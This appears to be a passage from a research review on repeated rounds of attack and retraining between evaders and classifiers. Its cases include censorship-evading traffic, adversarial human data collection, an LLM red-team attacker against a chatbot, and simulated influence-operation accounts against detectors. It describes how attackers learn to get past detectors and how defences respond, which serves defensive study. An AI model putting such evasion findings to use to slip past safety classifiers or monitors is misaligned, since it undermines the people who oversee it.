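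The evader initially succeeded 82.4% of the time. Four retrainings lowered this by 19.6, 10.4, 5.6 and 3.3 percentage points, to 43.5%. If each further reduction shrank by the same proportion as the last one did, evasion would level off at about 39%.

The evasion rate depends heavily on the evader. Two older tools evaded the classifier about 60% of the time at first and about 17% of the time after the same number of rounds. A censor who tested the classifier only with those tools would have thought it far more secure than it was.

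Increasing the classifier's input from 30 packets to 50 cut evasion from 82.4% to 43.6%, about as much as four rounds of retraining did. Increasing it to 100 packets cut evasion to 26.1%. F1 on undisguised traffic stayed above 97 out of 100. The drop in evasion suggests that the 30-packet classifier had already learned most of what it could from those packets. However, the evader in this test altered only the first 30 packets, and one that also altered later packets might evade detection more often.

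All these evasion rates come from an evader that could see all 30 packets before changing the first. A live evader has to handle each packet as it arrives. The evader succeeded only 33% of the time on the same dataset under that condition, with no retraining by the censor. So the fact that improvement slowed is more informative than the evasion rate reached when it did.

### Keeping one classifier frozen

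If attacks become less successful over several rounds, the classifier may have improved or the attackers may have changed. Running the same contest against a classifier that never changes helps distinguish these explanations.

In some early experiments, people acted as the attackers. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), people wrote 1,000 messages in each of three rounds to get past a classifier of offensive language, and after each round the researchers retrained it on all the rounds so far. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) extended this to twenty rounds, though on a task without malicious users. The model judged whether a statement followed from a paragraph. Paid workers wrote 550 statements a round and earned a bonus for each one that fooled the model, provided other workers agreed on the correct answer.

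One group of workers faced a model that the researchers retrained after every round on everything collected so far. A second group faced a frozen model, and a third wrote statements without seeing any model. The share of statements that fooled the retrained model fell over time, while the share that fooled the frozen model did not. This difference suggests that the fall was not due to workers becoming tired or less inventive.

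Wallace and colleagues then tested models trained on each group's statements on about 1,000 new statements, which experts had written without trying to fool any model. After twenty rounds, the model trained on statements written to fool a changing model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. In the first four rounds, however, the ordinary statements had produced the better model, so stopping after three rounds would have suggested the opposite conclusion. They used only ten paragraphs so that the model would improve quickly. A spam filter, which must handle a much wider range of text, would presumably improve more slowly.

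Tava (2026) used a frozen opponent to study the attacker instead. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* describes a language model that writes attacks on a chatbot and learns from the ones that succeed. (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) Tava updated the chatbot after every second attacker update in one run and kept it frozen in another. Tava then compared the variety of attacks for each harmful request with that of the untrained attacker.

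After 12 attacker updates, the variety of attacks had fallen to 0.496 of its original level against the frozen chatbot and to 0.891 against the changing one. After 24, the figures were 0.519 and 0.552. Updating the chatbot seems to have delayed the loss of variety without preventing it. In both runs, at least 80% of the attacks in the last few rounds began with the same four words.

The likely cause is the attacker's reward, which depended only on success. Attacks that resembled earlier successes worked about 13 percentage points more often than others, even against the frozen chatbot. Training may therefore have favoured close copies, which then supplied most of the next successes. Tava didn't change the reward to test this explanation.

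Attacks on Tava's frozen chatbot became more alike even though it had closed off nothing, so seeing attacks narrow doesn't prove to an operator that the classifier has closed off the alternatives. The attacks didn't become weaker either. Near the end of the run with a changing chatbot, 57% to 65% of attacks still succeeded against its current version, even though its score on the last examples in each update had been 100% since the eighth of its 12 updates.

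Each of those updates was small, so longer training might have helped more. Tava also ran each arrangement only once, and the two runs already differed by 0.16 in variety before the chatbot's first update, when their settings were still identical. The finding that attacks can narrow even when the defender does not change is therefore more reliable than the exact length of the delay.

### Populations of attackers

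If one attacker tends to settle on one style, an operator can train the classifier against a population of different attackers. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) does this for influence operations, in which states secretly run groups of social media accounts. The simulated attackers choose each post's emotion, whether to write or retweet, and how long to wait, and a language model supplies the text. The detector reads an account's posts one at a time, and after each one it can wait, flag the account or pass it as genuine.

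Tian and Rizoiu built three kinds of operator from real campaigns that Twitter had taken down. One copied the campaigns' posting habits, one had first learned to attract reactions, and one had first learned to evade a fixed detector. Each kind then played against its own detector with the goal of avoiding detection, attracting reactions, or both, which made nine contests. A tenth used an operator that never adapted. Both sides also practised against stored earlier versions of their opponents, to limit forgetting.

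The researchers then ranked the ten operators by how often all the detectors missed them, and trained a new detector on them from easiest to hardest. For comparison, they trained three others: one on the same operators in random order, one against a single kind of operator that had already learned to evade a detector, and one only on the archived campaigns.

Finally, they froze each detector and trained new operators for 100 updates each to evade it. The table shows the highest miss rate across the operators' three starting points.

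| Detector's training | Original operators | Fresh operators | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived campaigns only | 46% | 81% | 12% |
| One kind of operator | 33% | 64% | 13% |
| Ten operators, random order | 22% | 37% | 11% |
| Ten operators, easiest first | 16% | 23% | 10% |

The final test needs fresh attackers of several kinds. The detector trained against one kind of operator missed only 19% of the accounts run by the operator it had trained with, and 31% when a fresh operator started from the same habits. But it missed 64% when a fresh operator started by copying the archived campaigns.

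The population reduced misses without raising false positives, so the improvement didn't come from flagging all accounts more readily. It also slowed evasion. Fresh operators needed between 14 and 41 updates to get more than half their accounts past the detector trained on archives, but none managed it within 100 updates against the detector trained on operators ordered from easiest to hardest. Starting with the hardest operators was worse than using a random order, perhaps because an untrained detector had too few successes to learn from.

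A false positive rate of 10% would still be far too high for a platform to act on automatically. If 10 accounts in 1,000 belonged to an operation, the best detector would catch about 8 of them and flag 99 genuine users. The fresh operators could change only emotion, timing and whether to post or retweet, while a real operator could also change what the posts argue or who runs the accounts, and could keep trying for more than 100 updates.

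### Repeated failure or oscillation

The table compares the contests. The outcomes use different measures, so they don't form a ranking.

| Experiment | Rounds | Attacker | Data kept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Tan | 10 | Network that disguises malware, retrained each round | Not specified | Detection returned to 100% after each update and fell to 0% after each new attack |
| Rivas and Piplai | 2 to 9 | Programs trained to differ | Depended on the update method chosen | Accuracy fell to between 0% and 7% in many rounds and recovered after retraining |
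| Markasserithodi and colleagues | 3 | Language model, trained further each round | Latest successful attacks and harmless requests | Harmfulness on other attacks fell from 0.479 to 0.115 |
| Wu and colleagues | 4 | New evader each round | Original data and latest attacks | Evasion fell from 82.4% to 43.5% |
| Wallace and colleagues | 20 | Paid workers | Everything | Workers fooled the retrained model less often |
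| Tava | 12 chatbot updates | Language model, trained further each round | A sample of recent successes | Attacks narrowed but kept succeeding |
| Tian and Rizoiu | Until results stabilised or a limit was reached | Ten simulated operators | All earlier attacks and detectors | Fresh operators got at most 23% past the final detector |

Hu and Tan's detection rate swings between 100% and 0%, but these swings don't establish that the classifier is returning to earlier states. Each retrained forest could have been different from all the others and still have failed against the next disguise. Hu and Tan didn't test later forests on earlier disguises, so their result shows that the classifier repeatedly failed against new attacks, but not whether it oscillated.

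The run in which Rivas and Piplai kept each attacker for three rounds is more suggestive of oscillation. From the fourth round to the ninth, accuracy after the attack alternated between low and high: 4%, 31%, 2%, 25%, 0% and 25%. A detector that switched between two states could produce this pattern, but so could alternating batches of easy and difficult traffic. The two explanations can't be distinguished without testing old attacks on new versions of the detector.

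Markasserithodi and colleagues and Wu and colleagues found gradual improvement over three and four rounds, which are too few to rule out a long cycle. Wallace and colleagues have better evidence against a cycle. They tested the model from every round on examples pooled from all the rounds, and the model that faced a changing opponent performed better in the long run on this test too. They also kept all their data, which makes a return to earlier mistakes less likely.

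Among the experiments with neural networks, Novo and Morla's work on traffic detectors comes closest to showing oscillation. The detector trained only on the latest attacks soon missed nearly all the first-round attacks, so an attacker could have gone back to them. But Novo and Morla computed a new attack each time, and the first-round attacks never reappeared, so the experiment showed only the forgetting that oscillation requires.

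Researchers could check many of these experiments for oscillation with little work if they saved every classifier and every set of attacks, then tested each classifier against each set. For Hu and Tan's ten retrained forests and ten sets of disguised malware, that would take only 100 tests.
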